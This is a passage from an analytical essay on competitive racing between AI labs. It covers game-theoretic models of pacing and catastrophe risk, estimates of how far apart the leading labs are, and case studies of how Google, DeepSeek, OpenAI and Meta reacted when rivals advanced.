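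In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact that might prevent such a race. The laggard promises to stay out of one area of technology, and in return the leader shares technical knowledge from other areas. When technological leadership is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is in a middle range.

The number of competitors also affects the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them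 more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

### Where do competing firms stop?

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and decide when to stop. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology. In this model only new development is dangerous, so the hazard ends once both firms have stopped.

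Suppose Alder and Birch are developing such a technology, and each advances by one unit a year. A firm with technology level A, whose rival is at level B, earns exp(0.4A − 0.3B) billion dollars a year. The hazard rate is 0.1 a year for each unit of technology the more advanced firm has.

A small step forward raises all of Alder's future profits at a rate of 0.4 per unit, but it exposes those profits to a hazard of 0.1A. Alder therefore continues as long as the proportional gain is larger than the hazard, and stops when

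0.1A = 0.4, which gives A = 4.

If the two firms could agree on a common stopping point, they would take into account the damage each does to the other's profits. When both advance together, their profits grow at a rate of only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so they would stop when 0.1A = 0.1, at A = 1.

With a discount rate of 15 per cent, the outcomes are these:

| Both firms stop at | Chance of disaster | Each firm's yearly profit after stopping | Each firm's value at the start |
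|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 1 | 5 per cent | $1.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 4 | 55 per cent | $1.5 billion | $5.3 billion |

Competition leaves both firms worse off than if neither had started. But Alder can't fix this by stopping at 1 on its own. Birch would still gain 0.4 from each further unit and face a hazard of only 0.1, so it would continue to 4. Alder would lose business to Birch and still face the risk of disaster.

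Stopping at 4 is safe because if Alder stops, Birch sees it at once and has no reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh's results imply that both firms stop at exactly 4 in every equilibrium of this example.

Here, a firm whose rival never leaves the starting point would also stop at 4, because the rival's technology doesn't affect the proportional gain from a step. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a growing market according to their technology, so a step is worth more to a firm whose rival is close behind. With one set of numbers, a firm whose rival never leaves the starting point stops at 1.9, while competing firms can go as far as 3.5. This resembles the escape-competition effect, since rivalry makes getting ahead more valuable.

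The assumption that stopping ends the danger matters because, if a technology stays dangerous after firms stop improving it, stopping protects them only from the additional hazard of the next step. According to Fudenberg and Koh, a firm then stops when its proportional gain falls to the rate at which the hazard is growing, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. A severe but constant hazard would therefore never stop the race. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology would even prolong it, because firms would have less future profit to protect.

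### Slow news and distrust

Firms can stop together at 4 because each sees immediately when the other stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's variant where the news arrives late, a firm that stops first loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to the disaster until the rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain, although there are also equilibria in which both stop.

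In their numerical example, the hazard is constant at 1 a year, and one unit of progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, slow news alone can make the endless race an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, or more than seven years if the hazard is 0.6. A shorter delay can still make firms go too far, because each would prefer the other to stop first.

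Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. If news takes two years on average in the first example, three outcomes are possible:

- If each firm thinks there is less than a 9 per cent chance that its rival is rational, nobody stops in any equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may stop at once, or they may never stop.
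- Above 17 per cent, an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 per cent, its probability is at most 4 per cent.

These thresholds are low because a disaster would come within a year on average, so stopping is worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the rival will stop too. If the hazard were 0.6, every equilibrium would be an endless race unless each firm believed its rival was at least 38 per cent likely to be rational.

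Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for distrustful firms to stop racing. If each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, rational firms can stop together when news takes three years on average to arrive. They can't when it takes one year, because each firm then loses little by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Since both firms wait for proof, neither stops. Coordination becomes possible again when the average delay falls below about seven months, because a firm that stops first can then expect a rational rival to follow soon.

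### Pacing as an equilibrium

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can only continue at full speed or stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time. Their model also includes a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once its capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that may grow with the gap.

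Pacing means advancing more slowly than one could, so that safety work keeps up. To see when it is possible, suppose Alder and Birch earn the same profits as before and can advance by up to one unit a year, while safety advances by half a unit a year. Let the hazard be constant whenever either firm is above the safety threshold. The model then has three regions:

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Is permanent pacing by level firms an equilibrium? | Is constant racing an equilibrium? |
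|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 per cent a year | No | Yes |
| 5 to 20 per cent a year | Yes | Yes |
| More than 20 per cent a year | Yes | No |

The lower limit comes from comparing the two firms' joint choices. Their profits grow at a rate of 0.1 a year if both race and 0.05 a year, without risk, if both pace, so racing is worth the danger only if the hazard is below 0.05.

The upper limit comes from the case of a leader at the safety threshold whose rival always races. If the leader slows to the speed of safety progress, it gives up half a unit of progress a year, which lowers its profit growth by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Even against this rival, slowing down for a while is worthwhile if it avoids a hazard of more than 0.2.

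At a hazard of 10 per cent a year, pacing is worth $10 billion to each firm and racing only $6.7 billion. Racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down alone loses its position to a rival that keeps racing. Each firm will slow down only if it expects the other to do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh found that faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. A lower hazard can therefore do more harm. If the hazard is 25 per cent a year, firms can pace along the threshold and never face the hazard. If it is 3 per cent, they can't pace permanently, and constant racing has a 45 per cent chance of ending in disaster within 20 years.

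But the model doesn't prove that firms facing a low hazard will race all the time. Fudenberg and Koh rule out every other outcome only if firms discount the future heavily enough. With the profits in this example, the discount rate and the hazard would have to total more than 250 per cent a year.

### When level firms slow down

In the pacing equilibrium, each firm's speed depends on who is ahead and how far the leader is above the safety threshold. A laggard always races, both because its progress adds no risk, since only the leader's capability creates risk, and because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival.

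The leader may pause at once, never pause, or race until it is a chosen distance above the threshold and then pause until either safety or the laggard catches up. With a constant hazard of 10 per cent, a leader at the threshold slows to the speed of safety progress if it is up to 1.6 units ahead of the laggard. If its lead is larger, it races forever, because it would lose too much by letting the laggard catch up.

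Level firms at the threshold advance as fast as safety progresses. If they are up to 1.6 units above it, both pause until safety catches up. If they are further above it, the wait would be more than three years, and both race.

This is almost the reverse of what happens in the 2005 model of Aghion and colleagues, where the escape-competition effect operates:

| Position | Escape-competition model | Pacing equilibrium |
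|---|---|---|
| Level firms | Work hardest | Pace or pause, unless they are too far above the threshold |
| Leader | Does no research | Slows down if its lead is small enough, otherwise races |
| Laggard | Works less hard than a level firm | Advances at full speed |

Suppose Alder is at the safety threshold and Birch is two units behind. Alder races, and both firms face a hazard of 10 per cent a year. If a discovery immediately brings Birch level with Alder, both slow to half speed and the hazard disappears. In the escape-competition model, the same event would start the fastest period of the race. In Armstrong's model, it would remove the firms' remaining caution.

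These predictions differ because the firms have different ways to respond. In Armstrong's model, a level firm can't do anything after its rival cuts safety. In the pacing equilibrium, each firm knows that if it pulls ahead, its rival will race to catch up, so a level firm gains less by speeding up. The disaster is not the only reason for the contrast with the escape-competition model, in which firms pay for research and the leader's advantage soon stops growing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms advance for free and can earn more without limit.

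Slowing down is only one possible outcome, because constant racing is also an equilibrium at the same 10 per cent hazard. In that equilibrium, no firm changes speed when a laggard catches up. Predicting what will happen when the gap closes therefore requires knowing which equilibrium the firms expect.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI labs often develop capabilities internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm can use the delay to race secretly while its rival keeps to the slower pace.

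To deter cheating, each firm can threaten to race forever if it discovers that the other has broken the pattern. People may well respond this way, since players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to make an unsafe choice after their rival did. But by the time a firm discovers the cheating, its rival already has a lead. In the example, the cheat gains half a unit for each year it goes undiscovered, and keeps that lead when both firms race.

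At a hazard of 10 per cent, pacing is worth $10 billion, while cheating is worth $6.7 billion plus $1 billion for every year that it stays hidden. Pacing is therefore sustainable if cheating is detected within three years and four months. At a hazard of 6 per cent, racing is less dangerous, so cheating must be detected within about eight months. If the hazard is at least 20 per cent, pacing is sustainable however long detection takes, because a firm wants to pace even if its rival never punishes cheating.

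Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside AI labs could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. This would make pacing possible at lower levels of hazard, but when the hazard is below 5 per cent, firms in the example prefer to race even if they can see everything. When pacing and racing are both equilibria, better monitoring also can't ensure that firms choose pacing.

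### How much does each incentive contribute?

The two-firm models show how a race can slow down, but their numbers are only illustrative. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the race's speed comes from each incentive. His model has three identical AI labs and covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

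Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. The lab that arrives first is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Delay can reduce the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

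A lab compares what it loses from another month of delay with how much the delay lowers the cumulative hazard. With N labs and a discount rate of r a month, it accepts the delay only if the hazard falls by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain in total, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075. At that value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

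The required reduction is about 8.3 per cent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because later profits are worth less. The shared hazard adds 0.5 points, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 points. Under a rule that set the same research share for every lab, the required reduction would be only 0.25 per cent a month, because the whole hazard would count and no lab would gain a head start.

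Gan then removes the incentives one at a time:

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1 per cent | 37 months | 33 per cent |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| Common rule | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |

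The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the extra risk that racing creates compared with the common rule if Gan removes the contest first, and 39 per cent if Gan removes the shared-hazard incentive first. The average is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard will take more risk for any prize.

The contest's large share also follows from how Gan chose his numbers. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then set κ to whatever value would make them do so. The contest therefore accounts for all the haste that discounting and the shared hazard don't explain. In real labs, some of that haste could come from a need for revenue, which the model leaves out, or from a belief that the danger is small.

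How much of the labs' speed is due to the contest depends on the discount rate. Gan's rate is equivalent to 3 per cent a year. At the 15 per cent used in the earlier examples, discounting and the shared hazard would together account for 3.75 points of the same 8.3, and the contest for about 4.5 instead of 7.5. At about 33 per cent, discounting and the shared hazard would explain the labs' speed without the contest.

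The result also depends on the assumed danger. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, the contest's average contribution falls from 65 to 44 per cent. Below about 11.8 per cent, discounting and the shared hazard alone would make labs race faster than he assumed, so no value of κ fits. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are between 5 and 10 per cent. He argues that the danger is higher in a full-speed race than in general, but these estimates are below the 11.8 per cent threshold, which puts the result in doubt.

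The calibration also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. A more basic assumption is that safety knowledge grows with time. Without that growth, delay would only prolong the labs' exposure to danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down.

Other results depend less on how Gan divides the haste between the incentives. If every lab has to raise its share of computing power for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs race harder, increasing their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. More competitors also increase the risk, from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

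If one lab alone slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Rivals slow down less in response than they do in the pacing equilibrium because labs in Gan's model choose one speed for the whole period, so they can't wait for a rival to catch up or speed up when one breaks a promise.

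## What do the models predict for AI labs?

The race models make opposite predictions about what happens when a laggard catches up, so the forecast for AI labs depends on which model's assumptions fit them. In mid-2026, the top two labs were almost level, rivals matched new models within months, and customers could choose between several similar products. These conditions favour the escape-competition prediction that level labs speed up, although labs that fear a disaster and expect each other to slow down are likely to slow down themselves. Labs can't add much computing power at short notice, so a quick speed-up should appear in launch dates, staff moves and testing time before it appears in spending.

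### How close are the leaders?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, scores 150. By April 2026 the highest score was 161.3, so the frontier had risen by about 1.3 points a month. At that rate, the scores from June 2026 imply these distances:

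| AI lab | Best model on the index | Score | Distance behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | About a week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 6 months |

The order of the top two is uncertain. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, but GPT-5.5 Pro scores higher in the table. The difference is far smaller than the margin of error, so the two labs were effectively level.

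GPT-4 held Epoch AI's top score for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks. However, Epoch AI ranks models rather than companies, and a new model often overtakes one from the same lab. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98. According to the June 2026 scores, OpenAI had the top model for all but about three weeks of the preceding year.

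The count also treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even if the increase is within the margin of error. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks in February and March in the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, but it never led in the June version.

Companies have therefore held leads for longer than seven weeks, and those leads have often been small. This record doesn't fit the models in which any lead, however small, drives the laggard out of the race. Those models assume that the laggard can't overtake the leader, but Google overtook OpenAI in November 2025, though only for 23 days.

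### How fast do methods spread?

Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and modify the models. Epoch AI estimated that between January and May 2026, the best of these open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models and scored 8 points lower on the index. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

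Other measures give similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and finds that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading labs don't always release their best models.

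These figures measure how long rivals take to reach the same results, whether by copying, doing their own research or using more chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5's score eight and a half months later, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that it was trained with about a seventh as much computing power as GPT-5, so more chips are an unlikely explanation in at least this case. However, Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

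In the step-by-step model of Aghion and colleagues, h is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying alone. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to a catch-up rate of 1.7 to 3 a year, but h must be lower because the laggards' own research contributes to that rate. Fast copying weakens the incentive to lead, but proportionally less when the reward is larger. In the battery example with a price war, raising h from 0.1 to 2 would cut a level firm's effort from 0.90 to 0.24. If the leader's profit were 100 times larger, the same change would cut it only from 9.9 to 8.2.

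Copying could in principle end the race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Delaying publication restores part of the race, because the lab that made the discovery has a head start until it publishes.

### Customers, rivals and secrets

The escape-competition effect is strongest when customers switch easily, because labs with equally capable models then earn little. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other agentic tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. That suggests the products are close substitutes, but it doesn't show that customers switch. A company may stay with a slightly worse model because it has built its software around that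 model or trusts the supplier.

A shortage of chips could also soften competition. If two level labs are using all their chips to serve customers, neither gains much by undercutting the other, since it couldn't serve the customers it won. Both could then earn good profits while level, so they would have less reason to try to escape competition by innovating.

The number of rivals is harder to determine. In June 2026, two labs were within a point of each other, at least four more were within 9 points, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI were within 13. Two-firm models describe the top pair reasonably well, but they leave out the labs that could replace either of them. Gan's model assumes all labs are level. In it, each lab devotes 11 per cent of its computing power to capability research if there are two labs, 50 per cent if there are three, and 95 per cent, the maximum, if there are four. If each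 new lab also adds its own danger, the share devoted to research can fall as labs join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

Rivals may not see a lab's progress until it launches a model. Epoch AI's table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind research system without an index score. If a lab finishes a model three months before launching it, its rivals would underestimate the lab by about 4 index points at the recent rate of progress, almost two thirds of Google's distance from the top. Such secrecy can keep a laggard in the race, and it makes pacing harder.

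### What can a lab change within weeks?

A lab can't double its computing power in the weeks after a rival's launch, because data centres take a long time to build and labs have to contract for chips and electricity well ahead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. A lab that grew at that rate would add about 10 per cent a month, mostly under plans it had made before the rival's launch.

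It can move its existing chips from one use to another. In Gan's model, customers, capability research and safety research share the same chips, so more for one means less for the others. At full speed, a lab gives capability research 50 per cent, customers 45 per cent and safety 5 per cent. His formula implies these results when every lab moves chips into capability research:

| Change | Length of the 18-month period |
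|---|---|
| Take 10 percentage points from customers | 17 months |
| Take all 5 points from safety | 17.5 months |

A lab would have to take away more than a fifth of its customers' computing power to save a month. The gain is small because Gan assumes that doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power. If returns diminished less sharply, moving chips to research would save more time.

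Abandoning all safety research would save only about two weeks, but a lab that skips four weeks of pre-launch testing can launch four weeks sooner without more chips. The structural biologists Hill and Stein studied also hurried by spending less time on each project.

Labs can also shift computing power within research. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Moving a ninth of the experimental share to final runs would have doubled their computing power. This would bring a launch forward but set back later models, so an early launch doesn't prove that a lab's total effort has risen. Such shifts can be fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

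Staff numbers change slowly too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year, or 6 to 10 per cent a month. But hiring a few people who know how a rival achieved its result could help a lagging lab much sooner than general recruitment would.

Yearly spending is therefore a poor test of how labs react to a sudden change in the gap. Launch dates are a better test if the researcher knows what the lab had planned. A new model has taken the lead about every seven weeks, so a launch a month after a rival's may not be a response to it.

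### Could a small lead become permanent?

In a step-by-step race, a lead earns money while it lasts but doesn't make the leader's next advance easier. This could change if AI does much of the work of AI research. The leader's better model would speed up its research, which would produce a still better model, until nobody could catch up. Being ahead when this process began would be like winning a single-prize race. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in labs' technical skill could lead to large differences in capability.

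If two labs follow the same path, one four months behind the other, the gap between them at 1.3 points a month is about 5 points. If progress became four times as fast, the same four months would be a gap of 21 points. That is more than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if staff and chips stopped growing. Their condition is

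return to research × e × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when labs need less computing power to train an equally good model. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The number 6.5 measures how much capability improves with efficiency, and means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The value of e, the proportional increase in research effort from one more point, is unknown. The condition holds if e is above 0.15, which means that each point increases research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

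Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. From this, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that productivity rises 9 per cent with each point. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, although it appears to be strengthening.

The comparison could easily be wrong in either direction. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain, the top of the range in another survey they cite, would imply only about 4 per cent a point. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the gain of 9 per cent a point that they estimate. The average may also understate the current gain, since the latest models have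 probably added more to research per point than earlier ones did.

A lab's percentage lead need not grow even if progress accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even though no single organisation is. For example, suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in one lab's algorithms speeds up its own progress by 0.7 per cent and its rival's by 0.5 per cent. If both labs improve by 1 per cent, both speed up by 1.2 per cent, which is enough for their growth to accelerate. But a lab that is 1 per cent ahead improves only 0.2 per cent faster than its rival, so its percentage lead shrinks. The lead would grow only if each 1 per cent improvement sped up the lab's own progress by over 1 percentage point more than its rival's.

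Acceleration can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training that requires two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two use equal computing power, reducing one's use to zero only halves the total. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much more useful to customers, in which case a large research lead might bring little extra profit.

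Leads may also compound through revenue, since a better model earns more money to buy chips for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues think this already happens within individual firms. This feedback is slower than feedback through research. Outside investors also provide most of the labs' funds, and they can pay for a trailing lab's chips too.

### Predictions for four events

The predictions below apply to labs that care about profit and don't change their behavior because of disaster risk. The predictions also depend on the assumption that being ahead doesn't yet help a lab get further ahead.

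| Event | Leader's response | Laggard's response | Condition | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laggard draws level | Launches sooner, tests for less time | Works harder than when it was behind | Level labs earn little, or a decisive finish is near | Both labs keep to their earlier launch and testing plans |
| A leader pulls slightly ahead | Keeps up nearly the same effort | Stays in the race but works less hard than the leader | The laggard can still overtake | The laggard soon gives up frontier models, or outworks the leader for a long time |
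| A leader pulls far ahead | Eases off, and may hold back its newest model | Cuts back, or gambles on an unusual method | Methods spread slowly enough for the lead to last | The leader speeds up with nobody near it, or the laggard expands its ordinary research |
| A rival reveals a cheap method | Adopts it, then speeds up if others draw level | Adopts it, or returns to research it had given up | Labs had doubted the method would work, or can copy it cheaply | Laggards don't change their plans and get no closer within the usual four to seven months |

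The prediction for a laggard that draws level has the most support from theory and experiments, but the size of the response is uncertain. In the two-stage battery race, combined spending more than quadrupled. AI labs can't quadruple their spending within weeks, so an unchanged budget wouldn't refute the prediction, but unchanged launch and testing dates would count against it. The profits of level labs also matter. In the Zurich experiment, level players invested more than laggards only when being level paid nothing.

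A lead can be considered slight if it is shorter than the time rivals usually need to catch up, and large if it is longer. If they usually need four to seven months, a two-month lead is slight and a one-year lead is large. If leads began to compound, a two-month lead could be decisive, and the laggard might give up or gamble much sooner.

The prediction that a lab far ahead of its rivals will slow down is weaker. It fails in models where extending a lead also makes it safer. A leader may also keep working hard because it expects a new competitor or wants the technology for its own sake.

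Only a method that needs less computing power could speed up research quickly while the supply of chips is fixed. If it halved the computing power that research needs, every lab that adopted it would in effect double its computing power for research, which would otherwise take six months in Gan's model. Because the model assumes diminishing returns, research would go about 40 per cent faster. The models don't determine whether labs would then buy more chips or fewer. Each chip would achieve more, which is a reason to buy more, but a lab that expected rivals to copy the next method just as easily would have less reason to pay for finding it.

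### If labs take the risk of disaster seriously

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a sign that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did the same. But public statements are weak evidence, because a lab gains if it persuades its rivals to slow down.

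If labs do think this way, the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's later model gives these predictions. The last row extends their reasoning to an event that they don't model:

| Event | Leader's response | Laggard's response | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laggard draws level | Slows to the pace of safety work, or pauses | Does the same | The labs launch sooner or test less |
| A leader pulls slightly ahead | Slows down or pauses | Advances at full speed | The leader speeds up |
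| A leader pulls far ahead | Races | Races | The leader waits for its rival |
| A rival reveals a cheap method | Slows down if the method brings the labs level | Catches up, then slows down | The labs use the method to race while level |

These predictions assume that the danger is high enough, that rivals would discover a broken promise soon enough, and that each lab expects the others to slow down. Labs that are level with each other also race if they are already too far beyond what safety work can handle. A cheap method could push them past that point, and it would let a lab that cheated get further ahead before anyone noticed.

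If neck-and-neck labs speed up, they aren't in the pacing equilibrium, but they may still fear a disaster. Each may be racing only because it expects the others to. If they slow down, they may be pacing, or they may be short of chips or have a technical problem. What leads them to speed up again would help distinguish these explanations. Pacing labs should speed up when safety work reaches the standard they were waiting for, and labs short of chips should do so when the chips arrive.

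## What have AI labs done when the gap changed?

When a rival caught up or pulled ahead, AI labs usually moved staff and sped up launches within weeks. Their total spending rose later, often under plans they had already made. Large companies that fell behind stayed in the race, and one of them, Meta, spent much more. Several start-ups, however, stopped building frontier models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work because of security incidents, but only for weeks at a time, and new models continued to come out.

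Each case happened only once, so nobody can compare it with what the lab would have done without the rival's advance. The best available check is whether the lab had announced a launch or a budget before it learned of that advance.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced a similar model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had let few people use it. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, points out that Google had developed the underlying technology and should have had a years-long head start. Google was behind more in products than in research.

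The New York Times reported that within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management had declared a "code red" and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved people from research and from trust and safety to new AI products. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal plan to present more than 20 new products that year, shorten their reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept.

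Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, so Google could launch it in under four months without developing a new kind of model. Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready. The manager replied that senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

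Alphabet, Google's parent company, hardly increased its spending on data centres, equipment and buildings at first. It spent $31.5 billion in 2022 and $32.3 billion in 2023. In February 2023 it had told investors to expect a flat total, with more money for computing and less for offices, and it had just announced 12,000 job cuts. In the first year, Google mostly redirected people and money it already had. It merged its two AI research groups in April 2023 and launched the first Gemini models in December. The large increase in spending came in 2024.

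Google's behaviour fits the prediction that a laggard stays in the race as long as it can still overtake. The replacement effect may explain why it had waited. A chatbot that answers questions directly could replace searches that earn Google advertising money, so Google had less reason than OpenAI to launch one. Once OpenAI launched its chatbot, Google risked losing those searches even if it held back.

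### DeepSeek's cheap method

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out only in December, so DeepSeek, previously a laggard, had nearly caught up. DeepSeek charged less than 4 per cent of OpenAI's price for the model's output. It also published the weights and a description of the method, which showed other labs how to catch up too.

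A week later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". It released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, in line with the plan it had announced on 20 December to launch the model around the end of January. The clearer changes were in what it offered. Three days after R1 came out, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini too. In February OpenAI began to show users more of the model's reasoning, which R1 already displayed. In August it published its first open-weight language models since 2019.

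The spending announcements of that month are poor evidence that labs were reacting to R1, because such large investments must have been in preparation for some time. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, the day after R1 appeared. On 24 January, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would invest $60–65 billion in 2025, up from $39 billion.

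Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for AI, lost about $590 billion of its market value on 27 January because investors feared that DeepSeek's cheaper method meant labs would need fewer chips. Two days later, Zuckerberg told investors that it was too early to judge how DeepSeek would affect Meta's spending, but that Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's techniques. None of the big American companies then cut its spending plans. In the models, a cheaper method could lead labs to buy more chips or fewer. Here they bought more, although they might have bought just as many without DeepSeek.

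Chinese rivals responded as well. Alibaba released a new model on 29 January and promised in February to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years. Baidu, which had long defended closed models, said it would publish the weights of its next model.

The last section's prediction about a cheap method fits this case well. Labs studied the method, copied parts of it and changed what they gave away. The evidence that they also worked faster is weaker, because the quickest launch was already scheduled.

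### Meta, a laggard that spent more

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Developers found it disappointing, and the version Meta had entered in a popular public ranking turned out to be a different one, tuned for conversation. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the series. Meta had been a leading developer of open-weight models but was now clearly behind.

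Meta's first large response was to buy expertise. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI division. It also offered exceptionally high pay to researchers at rival labs, who knew how those labs had got their results.

Meta's spending on data centres and equipment is harder to interpret. Its annual totals can be set beside Alphabet's:

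| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $31.5 billion | $32.3 billion | $52.5 billion | $91 billion |
| Meta | $32 billion | $28 billion | $39 billion | $72 billion |

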